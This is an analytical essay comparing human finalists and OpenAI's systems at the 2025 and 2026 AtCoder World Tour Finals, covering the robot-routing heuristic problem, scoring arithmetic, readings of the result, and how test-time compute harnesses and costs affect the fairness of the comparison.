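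Between 10 and 100 robots stand on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, which may already contain one or two long walls. The program has to bring each robot to its own destination, using as few commands as possible in total. Each command moves a single robot or a whole group by one cell. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot is in the way.

Before the first command, the program may add walls anywhere on the grid and divide the robots into groups. It cannot change either afterwards.

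AtCoder's generator placed the robots and destinations at random, so a robot starts about 20 cells from its destination on average, counting across and down. Moving the robots one at a time, which is valid and easy to program, therefore takes about 200 commands for 10 robots and about 2,000 for 100, plus some detours.

A single group command can move 100 robots, but it moves them all in the same direction, and they have different destinations. Extra walls let robots in the same group stop at different places. Suppose ten robots stand at the left edge of the grid, each in its own row, and have to move 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 cells to the right. Moving them individually takes 55 commands. If the program puts them all in one group and builds a wall just past each destination, ten commands are enough, because each robot stops at its wall while the others go on.

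With real inputs, the robots have to move up and down as well, and their paths cross. A wall that stops one robot in the right place may block another that has to pass through the same row. The program must plan the walls, groups and commands together within two seconds.

The score was the number of commands plus 100 for each cell that separated a robot from its destination at the end, and lower was better. Moving a robot one cell closer took only one command, so it was almost always worth bringing every robot all the way to its destination.

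A contestant could start with individual routes and look for places where two or three robots can share a command. Alternatively, they could start by arranging the walls so that a long series of group commands delivers most of the robots, then move the remaining few individually. Small random changes can improve either plan, but they would rarely turn the first into the second, because a half-finished arrangement of walls mostly gets in the robots' way. To use the second plan, a contestant therefore has to think of it before making these small changes.

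### The ten-hour match

OpenAI's entry took the lead early and kept it for about seven hours, according to The Deep View's *Human wins final battle against AI coders*. Dębiak then overtook it, but OpenAI's entry was back in first place in the eighth hour. Dębiak submitted his last program with 46 minutes left and was ahead from then until the end.

"I was close to the model's score, and that pushed me to give everything," he said afterwards. He had slept about ten hours in three days while also competing in other events, and described himself on X as "barely alive".

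The live table gave only a rough idea of who was ahead. AtCoder calculated it from 50 test inputs and used 2,000 new ones for the final ranking. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so the live scores were about six times as noisy as the final ones.

Only a contestant's last working submission counted, even if an earlier one had been better. Contestants could resubmit without a penalty but had to wait five minutes each time, which allowed about 120 submissions in ten hours. The wait did not limit testing outside the submission system, and AtCoder supplied a program that generated unlimited practice inputs.

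Edwards reported that all competitors, including OpenAI, had to use identical hardware provided by AtCoder. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) also described the technical conditions as the same for both sides. This requirement makes sense for the machines that ran the submitted programs, since a faster machine could do more computation in two seconds. It is much less likely to have covered the computers that ran OpenAI's model, because models of that size normally run in data centres.

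Edwards described the AI as a custom reasoning model similar to o3. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, the model's second place was the first top-three finish by an AI in a premier coding or mathematics contest. An OpenAI spokesperson said such events let the company test how well its models plan over long periods and improve solutions by trial and error.

Dębiak had once worked at OpenAI, but inside knowledge would hardly have helped him, because heuristic contestants work separately on the same problem and cannot interfere with one another.

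Yoichi Iwata, one of AtCoder's organizers, explained the result by saying that the AI excelled at optimization but that Dębiak "arrived at a completely different solution", according to The Deep View. Iwata did not describe the two programs in that remark, so they may not have differed in the way sketched above. His remark suggests that Dębiak won through a better idea rather than more careful tuning.

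The Deep View took this as a sign that humans still had an advantage in creative problem solving. But every human except Dębiak finished below the AI, so the 2025 ranking shows an advantage for Dębiak more than for humans in general. One of the others, Shun_PI, recalled a year later in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) having "struggled with the difficult problems" and failed to find a good approach. If the AI lacked the decisive idea, most of the world's best heuristic programmers probably lacked it too.

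### What the 9.5% margin means

Dębiak finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's entry with 1,654,675,725,406. His score was about 9.5% higher.

These enormous numbers come from AtCoder's scoring formula. For each test, AtCoder took the best result that any competitor had achieved and compared everyone else's with it:

points for one test = 1,000,000,000 × best result / own result

A competitor's result on each test was the number of commands plus a penalty for any robots that missed their destinations. The lowest result earned a billion points, and a result twice as high earned half a billion. The final score was the sum over all 2,000 tests, so the maximum was two trillion.

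Dębiak therefore earned 90.6% of the possible points and OpenAI's entry earned 82.7%. If the best answer to a test took 300 commands, those percentages would correspond to about 331 commands for Dębiak's program and 363 for OpenAI's. Dębiak won but was still well short of the maximum, which means somebody else found a better answer than he did on many of the tests.

The size of the scores also shows that they come from the final tests, because 50 inputs could have earned at most 50 billion points. With 2,000 inputs, a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to luck with the test data.

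It would still be wrong to conclude that Dębiak was 9.5% better than the AI at heuristic programming. For one thing, the scores of any two competitors depend on what a third one does. Here is a contest with only two tests, in which lower results are better:

| | Result on test 1 | Result on test 2 | Points without Chie | Points with Chie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko | 100 | 200 | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
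| Ben | 125 | 160 | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 |
| Chie | 50 | 800 | | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Aiko and Ben are tied until Chie joins. Chie's excellent result on the first test halves the points the other two score there, so Aiko's advantage on that test is worth less. Ben moves ahead by almost 8%, although neither Aiko nor Ben has changed any code and Chie comes last.

The same thing could happen during the 2025 final. AtCoder recalculated every score in the live table whenever someone submitted a new program, so contestants could lose points, or even places, while they were still thinking.

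A percentage also depends on how much room for improvement a task leaves. Suppose the best possible answer to a test takes 1,000 commands, one program needs 1,010, and another needs 1,100. The first program scores about 9% more, but it wastes 10 commands while the second wastes 100, so by that measure it is ten times as good. Nobody could make this comparison for the 2025 task, because the best possible answers were unknown.

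A percentage also doesn't show how much work it took to achieve. Early in a contest, a contestant can often gain 10% in minutes by fixing something obvious, while the last 1% may take hours once the program is already very good. A single new idea can raise a score more than a day of small improvements, as one apparently did for Dębiak.

The formula does rank the programs, and after ten hours Dębiak's was clearly better than OpenAI's on this task. But each final has only one problem, and another problem could have produced a different winner.

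### The 2026 match

Before the finalists met again in Tokyo, Sakana AI's agent had won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, an online contest, finishing ahead of 804 humans.

The 2026 Heuristic final had much the same rules as the 2025 final but lasted two days. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 8:00 on the second.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 hours on one day | Two days, with no submissions overnight |
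| Wait between submissions | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Problem | Moving robots with group commands | Designed to help humans succeed |
| Dębiak | Competed and won | Did not compete |
| Winner of the exhibition match | Dębiak, by 9.5% | OpenAI system, by a wide margin |

According to Understanding AI, the organizers chose a problem designed to help humans. That might mean a problem where success depended on finding an unusual approach, since one that mostly rewarded tuning would have favoured the AI if it was already excellent at optimization in 2025.

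The finalists' preferences show that heuristic problems differ in this way. In answers to AtCoder, bowwowforeach described enjoying "simulated annealing speed-up battles", in which contestants use much the same method and compete to make it run faster, while Eijirou preferred problems that require "deep and natural observations".

Another finalist, nikaj, preferred problems with low variance, where a program's score varies little from one input to the next, because they are faster to test. If a change improves the average score by 1% but scores on individual inputs typically vary by 10%, the random error in an average of 100 tests is 1%, as large as the improvement. Reducing the error to 0.5% takes 400 tests, and even then the improvement is only reasonably clear.

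At two seconds per test, 400 tests take over 13 minutes on a single processor core. Testing 50 changes this way would take a contestant 11 hours. Contestants can shorten this by running tests in parallel or comparing two programs on the same inputs, but a system with a lot of computing power can try far more changes in the same time. A problem that favours humans would presumably make this advantage less important.

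The longer schedule could have helped the humans too. In 2025, Dębiak came from behind late in the match on very little sleep. Two days gave people more time to find and develop a new approach, and the overnight break let them rest.

But the stop applied only to submissions. AtCoder's rules for the final did not forbid thinking or testing overnight, and the ten-hour stop was as long as the whole 2025 final. Most of the human finalists had told AtCoder that they slept six to ten hours a night. If OpenAI left its system running, it would have gained several hours of work on anyone who slept that long.

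The OpenAI system "completely demolished human competitors", as Dębiak put it to Understanding AI.

Its first place alone is weak evidence of progress. The 2025 entry had already beaten every human except Dębiak, who did not compete in 2026, so a system no better than the old one might also have won. The rest of the field does not look much weaker than in 2025. At least four of the twelve were returning finalists, including terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, and montplusa, who came fifth that year.

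The system's margin of victory is the better evidence. The lead changed in the last hours of the 2025 final, but in 2026 the system finished well ahead on a problem that was supposed to suit people.

Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict exactly. The match had lasted two days, so by his guess the finalists would have needed at least about twice as long.

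Time is a more useful measure of the gap here than a percentage, because improvements become harder to find. Suppose a good contestant reaches 80 points after one hour, 90 after five, 93 after ten and 95 after twenty. Gaining two points takes a few minutes at the start and ten hours at the end. Dębiak accounted for this by estimating the gap in days of work.

He was also well placed to make the estimate, because he had won the same final a year earlier and knew from experience how scores rise over a long contest. He had no loss of his own to explain away, since he did not compete this time.

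The uncertainty he mentioned is real, however, because he had to guess how the humans' scores would have risen after the contest ended. If they had only kept refining their programs, their scores might have levelled off below the system's. But if one of them had found a much better approach, as Dębiak apparently did in 2025, catching up could have taken a single afternoon.

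## Four readings of the result

The win in Tokyo can be read in four ways. Some people think humans have lost contest programming for good. Others accept the win but say it applies only to a small part of programming. Sceptics doubt that a single match can justify the headlines, and some competitors enter contests for reasons that an AI's score does not affect.

### Humans have lost contest programming for good

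After the 2026 finals, Understanding AI predicted that people would probably never again have a "realistic shot" at beating the strongest AI models in a programming contest. The case rests on three premises:

1. The finalists were among the best programmers in the world, and the OpenAI system beat all of them in both divisions, even though the organizers had picked a heuristic problem to help the humans.
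2. Today's models can find impressive and elegant solutions much more quickly than people.
3. Future models will only get better.

So humans will do worse in later matches than in this one, unless the best humans improve just as fast. Minaiev says OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier, and nobody expects a human finalist to improve that much in half a year.

The claim is bolder than it may sound, because humanity needs only one winner. In 2025, eleven of the twelve Heuristic finalists finished below the AI, and Dębiak's win still counted as a victory for humans. Suppose each of twelve finalists has a 5% chance of outscoring the system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

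1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

which is certainly a realistic shot. With a 1% chance each, it falls to 11%. In practice the finalists' chances rise and fall together, since a problem that defeats the system gives all of them an opening, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, humans as a group are out of contention only if every single finalist has almost no chance.

An obvious comparison is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which lost 4–2 to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. OpenAI's entries in the Heuristic Division also lost one year and won the next, and both companies sponsored the events in which their machines competed.

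Later events in chess fit the comparison less well. IBM retired Deep Blue, and the best humans held their own against other programs for several more years. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003. Kramnik then lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in 2006, and matches on equal terms between champions and computers mostly ended. If OpenAI's win in Tokyo is like Deep Blue's in 1997, humans may still have some good results ahead, whereas Understanding AI's prediction requires it to be like Deep Fritz's win in 2006.

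The margin suggests that the result is closer to computer chess in 2006 than in 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by a single point over six games in 1997, while the OpenAI system scored almost twice as much as the best of the twelve people in the Algorithm Division.

### The win concerns a small part of programming

According to the subtitle of the same Understanding AI article, human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet". A reader can fully accept the win and still agree with that.

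The text of a contest problem defines the task completely, and a computer judges the result. Much of a programmer's work is different. If an airline asks for a less confusing booking page, somebody has to find out what confuses the passengers, decide what to change, and persuade the people who run the payment system to agree. No hidden test can confirm that the new page is right. A system could therefore win every contest and still be unable to do much of a programmer's job.

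Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general form of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer or a person can easily check success, and on open-ended ones. They discuss AI research rather than programming contests, and write that most tests of whether AI can automate such research use verifiable tasks, on which AI has progressed rapidly. When their own project, CRUX, tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

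Kapoor and colleagues add an argument that would apply even if AI became excellent at open-ended work. They expect AI's effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless people reformed them too. In software, a company with a tireless programmer would still need time to agree on what it wanted. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

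Understanding AI's "not yet" suggests that programmers are safe for a while, which differs from the claim of a growing chasm. If the chasm really is growing, better contest results are no sign that AI is about to take over the rest of the job.

Dębiak has defended a human role as well. He told the Polish news agency PAP that even if AI comes to write all the code, people will still define what to build and what it should do, according to *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), a profile in a South Korean newspaper. He also values the ability to judge which approach is promising and to develop an untested idea to the end.

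His 2025 win is an example of that second ability. He thought a full design of groups, routes and walls would be too complicated to program in ten hours. So he put the robots into one group, sent it along a fixed route, and had his program improve the result by changing the walls. At the end, the program moved the stragglers individually. But this was also a contest, and the OpenAI system easily won the same division a year later, so contest AI may also have good judgement about approaches. His case is stronger for deciding what to build, because in a contest the problem writer has already decided that.

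Some people go further and deny that solving contest problems is a meaningful ability. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports hearing this about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Critics argue that IMO problems are designed to be solvable with techniques a competition-minded high schooler would know, while the designers of AI systems can draw on a vast body of knowledge. Bradford, a high school student in New York, disagrees. The dismissal is even less convincing for the AWTF, which included two problems that no finalist solved. The argument that the win has limited significance also doesn't depend on this dismissal, since an ability can be real and still be narrow.

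### One match cannot carry the headline

The Decoder announced that OpenAI's AI "beats every human at AtCoder". Readers could take that to mean everyone who uses the platform, when the system had in fact beaten the finalists in Tokyo. The sceptical case against such headlines starts from three facts about the match:

1. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered its own system, so it had an interest in the outcome.
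2. The system's harness scaled up test-time compute, and the amount and cost of that computing power are unknown.
3. The Algorithm result comes from one set of five problems, all by the same writer.

To a sceptic, the match proves only that this system outscored these people on these problems. It does not prove that AI is better than humans at competitive programming in general, or that it would be better with comparable resources. A sceptic can hold this view without predicting that humans would win a rematch.

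The weakness of a single result is easy to calculate. Take two possibilities: either the system would win 99% of such matches, or it is evenly matched with the best human and would win 50%. Someone who starts out thinking both equally likely should, after one win, put the chance of the first at

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66%

If the two matches are independent, a second win, like the one in the Heuristic Division, raises this to about 80%, which is still far from certain. Someone who thinks humans have lost for good would reply that the calculation leaves out the margins of victory, and that evenly matched opponents rarely finish so far apart.

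Competitors raised several of these objections about earlier contests. Dębiak wrote after his 2025 victory that a single contest hardly allows definite conclusions, as 홍 recounts. His caution is more credible because the result favoured him, and the same logic applies when the AI wins. He was much blunter, though, about the 2026 Heuristic match.

Commenters on a Codeforces blog by jonathanirvings had a similar discussion about OpenAI's perfect score at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. OpenAI had said that its models solved the problems "under ICPC oversight", and one commenter wondered what the oversight had entailed. Another called the result a landmark but suspected that ICPC problems had an AI-friendly "flavour". That suspicion is harder to maintain about the 2026 Heuristic problem, which the organizers designed to help humans. They are not known to have done anything similar for the Algorithm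 problems.

The three facts weaken different claims. Not knowing how much computing power the system used makes it hard to compare the efficiency of humans and AI. This matters less to a finalist who wants to know whether to expect another defeat, because the system won however much it used. Five problems are too few to establish a general advantage, even if the system used little computing power.

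### Little changes for the people who compete

Kevin Sun's stated aim for the final, "Lose gracefully to LLMs", treats defeat as likely and bearable. One argument for this attitude is that human contests exist for the people who enter them. If they enter for the title, the company or the pleasure of solving a problem, they can still have these when an AI is stronger. The title at this final still went to a human. Chess players still hold tournaments, although a phone can now beat the world champion.

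Several Japanese finalists gave AtCoder reasons for competing that fit this argument. The Heuristic finalist terry_u16 likes to spend holidays on competitive programming or fighting games and said, "Maybe I just like competing with others." MathGorilla came "to meet competitors stronger than me". bowwowforeach wanted to program but had nothing to make, and contests solved that problem. In the Algorithm Division, noimi looked for another kind of competition after not being selected for a Japanese mathematical olympiad training camp.

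The Chinese finalist tour1st half-jokingly hoped to reach the "Top 11", which in a field of twelve means not coming last. That goal depended only on how the other humans placed.

These answers date from before the match, and the questionnaire did not ask about AI. They show why people compete, but not how they felt after losing. Not everyone was as relaxed as Sun. The Heuristic finalist nikaj had hoped to stop the AI from winning, so the result must have mattered to at least one competitor.

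People in neighbouring fields have addressed the question more directly. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025) writes as a competitive Go player who regularly uses AI to practise and review games. The author believes that Go programs stronger than any human, widely available since 2017, have made little difference to how well people play. In mathematics, Bradford sees a solid argument that AI has "solved the IMO" but thinks the technology has not meaningfully affected the contests.

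Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician who coached the United States IMO team from 2013 to 2023, has a more demanding version of this view. In *四次带队夺得奥赛团体冠军，这位数学家如何看待AI冲击？* (刘, 2026), an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Loh said that he was already telling people ten years ago not to enter mathematics contests to prove themselves more capable than others. He thinks the real value of contests is that they bring together young people who love thinking and who may later work on harder and more meaningful problems. On his view, little changes for students who enter for that reason. But he also thinks too many people waste their time trying to show that they are a better "machine", and a great deal changes for them because they now have AI as a competitor.

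The idea that contests and their competitors might have different futures predates the match. *AI might erase CP, but not us* (purplesyringa, 2024), a Codeforces essay whose title abbreviates "competitive programming", describes how its writer quit online contests two years earlier and offline ones later. purplesyringa no longer wanted to solve problems but kept returning to the site, so the community can still matter to someone who has lost the wish to compete.

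### Which views can be true together

Understanding AI combined two of these views in one article, arguing that humans have probably had their last realistic chance in contests but that programmers still have work to do. Sun's remark is also compatible with the belief that humans have lost for good, since people who expect to win don't plan to lose gracefully. A person could consistently hold all three opinions. Many chess players would recognize the combination, because they still play even though humans can no longer beat computers at chess and being good at it is not the same as being good at business or science.

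The sceptics mainly dispute the claim that humans have lost for good, and even on that point the two sides disagree about how much this match proves. A sceptic could consider the Tokyo result weak evidence and still expect AI to win every future contest because of its results elsewhere.

A less obvious tension is between the view that the win covers only a small part of programming and the view that contests are good training. 홍 concludes that Dębiak's long experience of failing and correcting mistakes built his judgement, and that this process keeps its value whoever wins. That is true only if contest skills are useful elsewhere, yet the people who see the AI's win as narrow doubt that its contest skills carry over in the same way. Both views can be right if practice affects people and AI models differently. A student who spends years on hard problems may also learn patience and how to recover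 from a mistake, while a model may get better at automatically graded problems and little else. The match in Tokyo provides no evidence about whether this difference exists.

The disagreements come down to four questions:

1. Did the humans and the system compete on equal terms? Sceptics need a fair comparison before they will call the AI better. Those who think humans have lost for good can concede some inequality, as long as it does not explain the win.
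2. Will the AI's lead last, and does it extend to other contests? One good human result against a leading system would count heavily against Understanding AI's prediction. A series of AI wins on different kinds of problems would answer the complaint about a single set of five.
3. Does winning contests carry over to a programmer's work? If it does, Kapoor and colleagues' distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks matters much less for programming than they think it does for research.
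4. What are contests among humans for? If they exist to find the best human, or to give people problems and company, they can go on as before. If competitors mainly want proof of a rare and useful ability, the AI's win has made that proof worth less.

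## Did the humans and the machine compete on equal terms?

The twelve finalists and the OpenAI system did not have equal resources, but they worked on the same five problems during the same seven hours, and the same judge tested their programs. The problems were new, so the system could not have learned the solutions in training.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

The Decoder reported that Borys Minaiev spoke on the livestream about a GPT-5.6-class model with a small harness. Its account of his remarks includes no cost, number of parallel runs or number of submissions, and OpenAI does not seem to have published these figures since.

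Unlike its AtCoder entry, OpenAI's entry at the 2025 ICPC World Finals chose its answers "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison quoted. Its first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems.

The progress Minaiev described over the six months before the match could therefore have come from a better model, a better harness or more computers, and his estimate does not separate their effects.

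### How a harness turns computing power into solved problems

OpenAI has not published the design of its harness, so the steps below describe the general method, and the system in Tokyo may have worked differently. The example is the painting machines problem from AGC 023, where the correct answers for two, three, four and five squares are 1, 4, 16 and 84.

1. The harness gives the model the same problem many times. Models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ. One attempt might produce a program that prints powers of four, which fits the first three answers.
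2. It also asks for a slow program that is almost certainly correct. The prompt in *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes a contest-programming system, tells the model to avoid "any optimizations or advanced algorithms" here. For the painting machines, the slow program would go through every order.
3. It runs both programs on small inputs. With five squares, the slow program prints 84 and the candidate prints 64, so the candidate is wrong.
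4. It times the surviving candidates on a large input. A program with the right formula may still be too slow for a million squares if it recalculates every factorial from the beginning.
5. It sends the failures back to the model. A prompt that includes "five squares, expected 84, got 64" gives the model something definite to repair.
6. It picks one or more of the surviving programs and submits them. If the judge rejects them, the harness starts another round.

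Much of the benefit comes from testing. Suppose the harness generates 5,000 programs and one in a thousand, or about five, are correct. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one only about 1% of the time. Now suppose tests on small inputs eliminate 99% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. About 55 programs remain, and ten random picks from these would include a correct one about 65% of the time. Testing makes the harness much more likely to submit a correct program, even though the model is no better at solving the problem.

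Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, measured how much selection matters. They used gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to generate 5,000 programs for every subtask of the IOI 2025 problems. Each problem has 2 to 12 subtasks that earn partial points. Random selection from this pool scored 300 out of 600 points, while their own method, GenCluster, scored 447.

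GenCluster runs all the programs on 100 test inputs and groups those that print identical outputs. The model then compares programs from different groups, two at a time, and GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins. A majority vote on the outputs scored only 314. On a hard problem most programs are wrong, and many probably make the same mistake, so the most common output is unreliable.

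More computing also helped, but with diminishing returns. GenCluster scored 332 points with 50 programs per subtask, and raising that number to 5,000 added 115 points, or about 57 for each tenfold increase.

Better models can succeed with fewer attempts. Samadi and colleagues report that AlphaCode 2, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, generated up to a million programs per problem to outperform 85% of Codeforces participants. OpenAI's specialized model for IOI 2024 used up to 10,000 per problem, and its successor o3 needed only 1,000 and a simpler selection procedure. The existence of a harness in Tokyo is therefore weak evidence of how many programs it generated.

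### What training and GenCorrect each contributed

GenCorrect, an NVIDIA method that Ginsburg's group documented in detail, gives a clearer idea of how much a harness can add. In each round, the small model in their tests writes up to 200 programs for a problem. GenCorrect discards those that don't compile, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs, and submits one from each. The prompts for the next round include earlier programs and their scores. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows per problem.

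| Small NVIDIA model on the IOI 2025 problems | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Before contest training, one program per problem | 130 |
| After contest training, one program per problem | 291 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 |

Training added 161 points and GenCorrect another 177, so the two contributed about equally. Extra attempts did not make up for a lack of training. Before contest training, the model reached only 272 points even when the researchers counted the best of 200 attempts on each subtask, and after training it beat that score with a single attempt.

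The gains would probably be smaller in AtCoder's Algorithm Division. At the IOI, the judge shows which subtasks a program has solved, so the next round can build on partial success. AtCoder's judge, like the ICPC's, only accepts or rejects a program, so a harness has to get most of its information from its own tests. On the twelve problems of the 2025 ICPC final, the same NVIDIA model solved 8.6 on average after one round and 9.4 after five.

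### Many runs against one person

A thousand copies of a model can do 7,000 hours of work in the seven hours a person has to think, so equal time on the clock does not mean equal effort. After his 2025 win, Dębiak said one of AI's strengths was its ability to try changes in many directions at once, according to 홍.

In another setting, its long online heuristic contests, AtCoder bans human contestants from using what amounts to a harness. *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* prohibits using scripts to make an AI produce many outputs and then select among them by score or test results. In an update on 30 July 2026, after the finals, AtCoder added that it was considering separate "human only" and "with AI" divisions for those contests.

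The Algorithm final's lenient treatment of wrong submissions also favoured whichever side had more programs to try. Someone who writes one program at a time gains little from it, but a harness with dozens of plausible candidates could use the judge as one more test. Having many candidates to submit would have helped much less under AtCoder's rules for the Heuristic final, which included a waiting time and fresh final tests, and the system won that match too.

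The twelve finalists also worked in parallel and had 84 hours between them. If AtCoder had counted every problem that at least one of them solved, their combined score would still have been 4,300 points, the same as tour1st's alone, because no finalist solved C or E. A team of twelve might have scored higher, since the finalists could not share ideas, whereas a harness can pass a useful partial result from one run to the next. But the simple objection that one person faced many runs does not explain why twelve people working separately all missed the same two problems.

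It isn't clear that the system needed many runs either, at least for the problems it solved early. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), published on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes a test using a problem from a November 2026 Codeforces contest. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, after almost 110 minutes of the two-hour contest. The testers gave it to newer models offline, with one prompt each. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16.

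Both programs gave the same answers as a brute-force program on 10,000 small inputs, and the same answers as each other on six large ones. The testers did not submit either program to Codeforces, so a shared mistake on large inputs could have gone unnoticed. The models also had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven.

Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution to the same problem. It responded with a command to write and run a brute-force program to check its guess, but the testers had turned off its tools. Models can now start this kind of check without instructions from a harness.

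These models came out months after the match in Tokyo, so their results do not show what the July system could do in one run, but they make it less plausible that a very hard contest problem requires thousands of parallel attempts. For A, B and C, a few runs may well have been enough. A large amount of computing is most likely to have mattered on D and E, where the system failed repeatedly.

### What the win may have cost

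Published costs for other AI results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so they hardly narrow down what the Tokyo contest cost OpenAI. Sakana AI won an online heuristic contest with about $1,300 of computing. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each of ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science at less than $2,000, at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and several million dollars to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in a few days.

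Willison also pointed out that OpenAI's figure for the ten results left out how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. A bill covering every run in the Algorithm final would not have this gap, because the system solved all five problems.

The OpenAI system's cost matters for only some claims about the match, such as whether the system was more efficient than the best human, tour1st. If a finalist's time is worth $200 an hour, tour1st's seven hours cost $1,400, or about 33 cents for each of the 4,300 points scored. At that rate, the system's 8,300 points would cost about $2,700, so the system was more efficient if it cost less than that. If it cost $2,000 per problem, or $10,000 in all, tour1st was almost four times as efficient.

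Neither figure changes the fact that the system solved C and E and no finalist did. Anyone can check this on the scoreboard, but nobody can check whether the system was more efficient than a human without knowing what it cost to run. Hiring a few more people of the same standard might not have helped, since twelve had already failed. A company with a valuable problem that its best people cannot solve may care only about whether the system can solve it. For work that many people can already do, whether the system is worth using depends on its price.

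When NVIDIA ran its own system on the IOI 2026 problems, it disclosed that it used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once. Ginsburg's group at NVIDIA called the result a comparison under the same time and submission limits, not an "equal-resource comparison with human contestants". The same description fits the match in Tokyo, but OpenAI has not said how many chips it used.

### Fatigue and sponsorship

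A model does not get tired, and the 2026 Algorithm final was two hours longer than the one before. Tiredness may have hurt the finalists' performance towards the end, when no human had yet solved C or E, but it cannot explain the system's lead after only two hours. The longer contest did not only hurt the humans, since tour1st must have solved at least two of three problems after that point. Nobody competed in both divisions, so none of the twelve finalists had just finished the two-day Heuristic match.

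OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason to scrutinize the match, but there is no sign that it gave the system an unfair advantage. The most serious concern would be early access to the problems, but a system given problems D and E in advance would hardly have failed on them for hours in public. A sponsor might also want problems that suit its product, but according to Understanding AI, the organizers chose the Heuristic problem to help humans.

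However, OpenAI could choose when to compete. It stayed out of the Algorithm Division in 2025 and entered a year later, when its models were much stronger. Human finalists choose too, but they must first qualify and get few chances. A company that enters only when it expects to do well will have a better record than one that enters every year. This is a reason not to judge AI by its win rate in exhibition matches, but it does not invalidate the win in Tokyo.

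### How much five problems can prove

The system and tour1st both solved A, B and D, but only the system solved C and E. If the two were equally strong, each would be equally likely to solve a problem that the other missed. The chance that the system would solve both C and E would then be ½ × ½, or 25%. By the usual statistical standard of 5%, that is far too high to rule out luck. It would take five such problems, all solved only by the system, to bring the chance down to about 3%.

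This calculation is rather favorable to the humans because it compares the system with tour1st, the best of the twelve finalists on the day. A fair test against one opponent would choose that person before the match. The system's lead over any other finalist would have been at least as large. Its easy win in the other division, on a very different kind of problem, is further evidence of its strength.

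Luck also affects the result of a single run. Ginsburg's group ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the IOI 2026 problems, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The best human scored 498.27, so the same method could win or lose against the same person. In Tokyo, the OpenAI system would have lost if it had solved neither D nor E. If it had, say, an independent 70% chance of solving each within seven hours, it would have missed both 9% of the time.

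The match is good evidence that the system can solve problems at this level, because each accepted program proves that the system solved one. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system would win.

### What would settle the question

OpenAI could answer most of the objections by publishing a few figures. The most useful would be the total computing used for each match, including all the failed work on problems D and E, and its cost at public prices. The number of parallel runs and the number of submissions per problem would show how much the system depended on trying many programs. OpenAI could also say whether any employee helped choose what to submit.

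Repeating the match with a limit on spending would be better still. This is possible even though the problems are now public, because GPT-5.6 was ready for release in the week of the match and its original training data cannot have included solutions written afterwards. As long as that version remains available, outside researchers could run it offline on the same five problems with their own harness, but only OpenAI could repeat the match with the original system.

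OpenAI has limited compute in a contest before. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a challenge in which more than 1,000 participants had to train a model within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. That limit applied to training, but a limit on test-time compute could work in the same way.

Researchers could run the system on the Tokyo problems ten times at each of three budgets, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 for the whole set, with the same seven-hour limit. The aim would be to find the smallest budget at which it usually solves A, B, C and at least one of D and E, which is what it needed to beat tour1st. If $100 were enough, the number of parallel runs and the size of the bill would hardly matter. If it took $1 million, hiring tour1st would be cheaper for most purposes, though the system would still have solved two problems that no finalist solved.

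## Does the AI's lead hold in other programming contests?

Before the match in Tokyo, AI systems had finished ahead of every human in two other programming contests. A month after the match, another AI system did the same at the IOI.

| Contest | AI result | Best human result | AI system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI sixth | First to fifth | General reasoning models | Live, in an online track |
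| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | GPT-5 and an experimental model | Live, with an official ICPC judge |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Advanced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Live and remote, under the organizers' guidance |
| AHC058, December 2025 | Sakana AI first | Second | Harness using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Live, by special permission |
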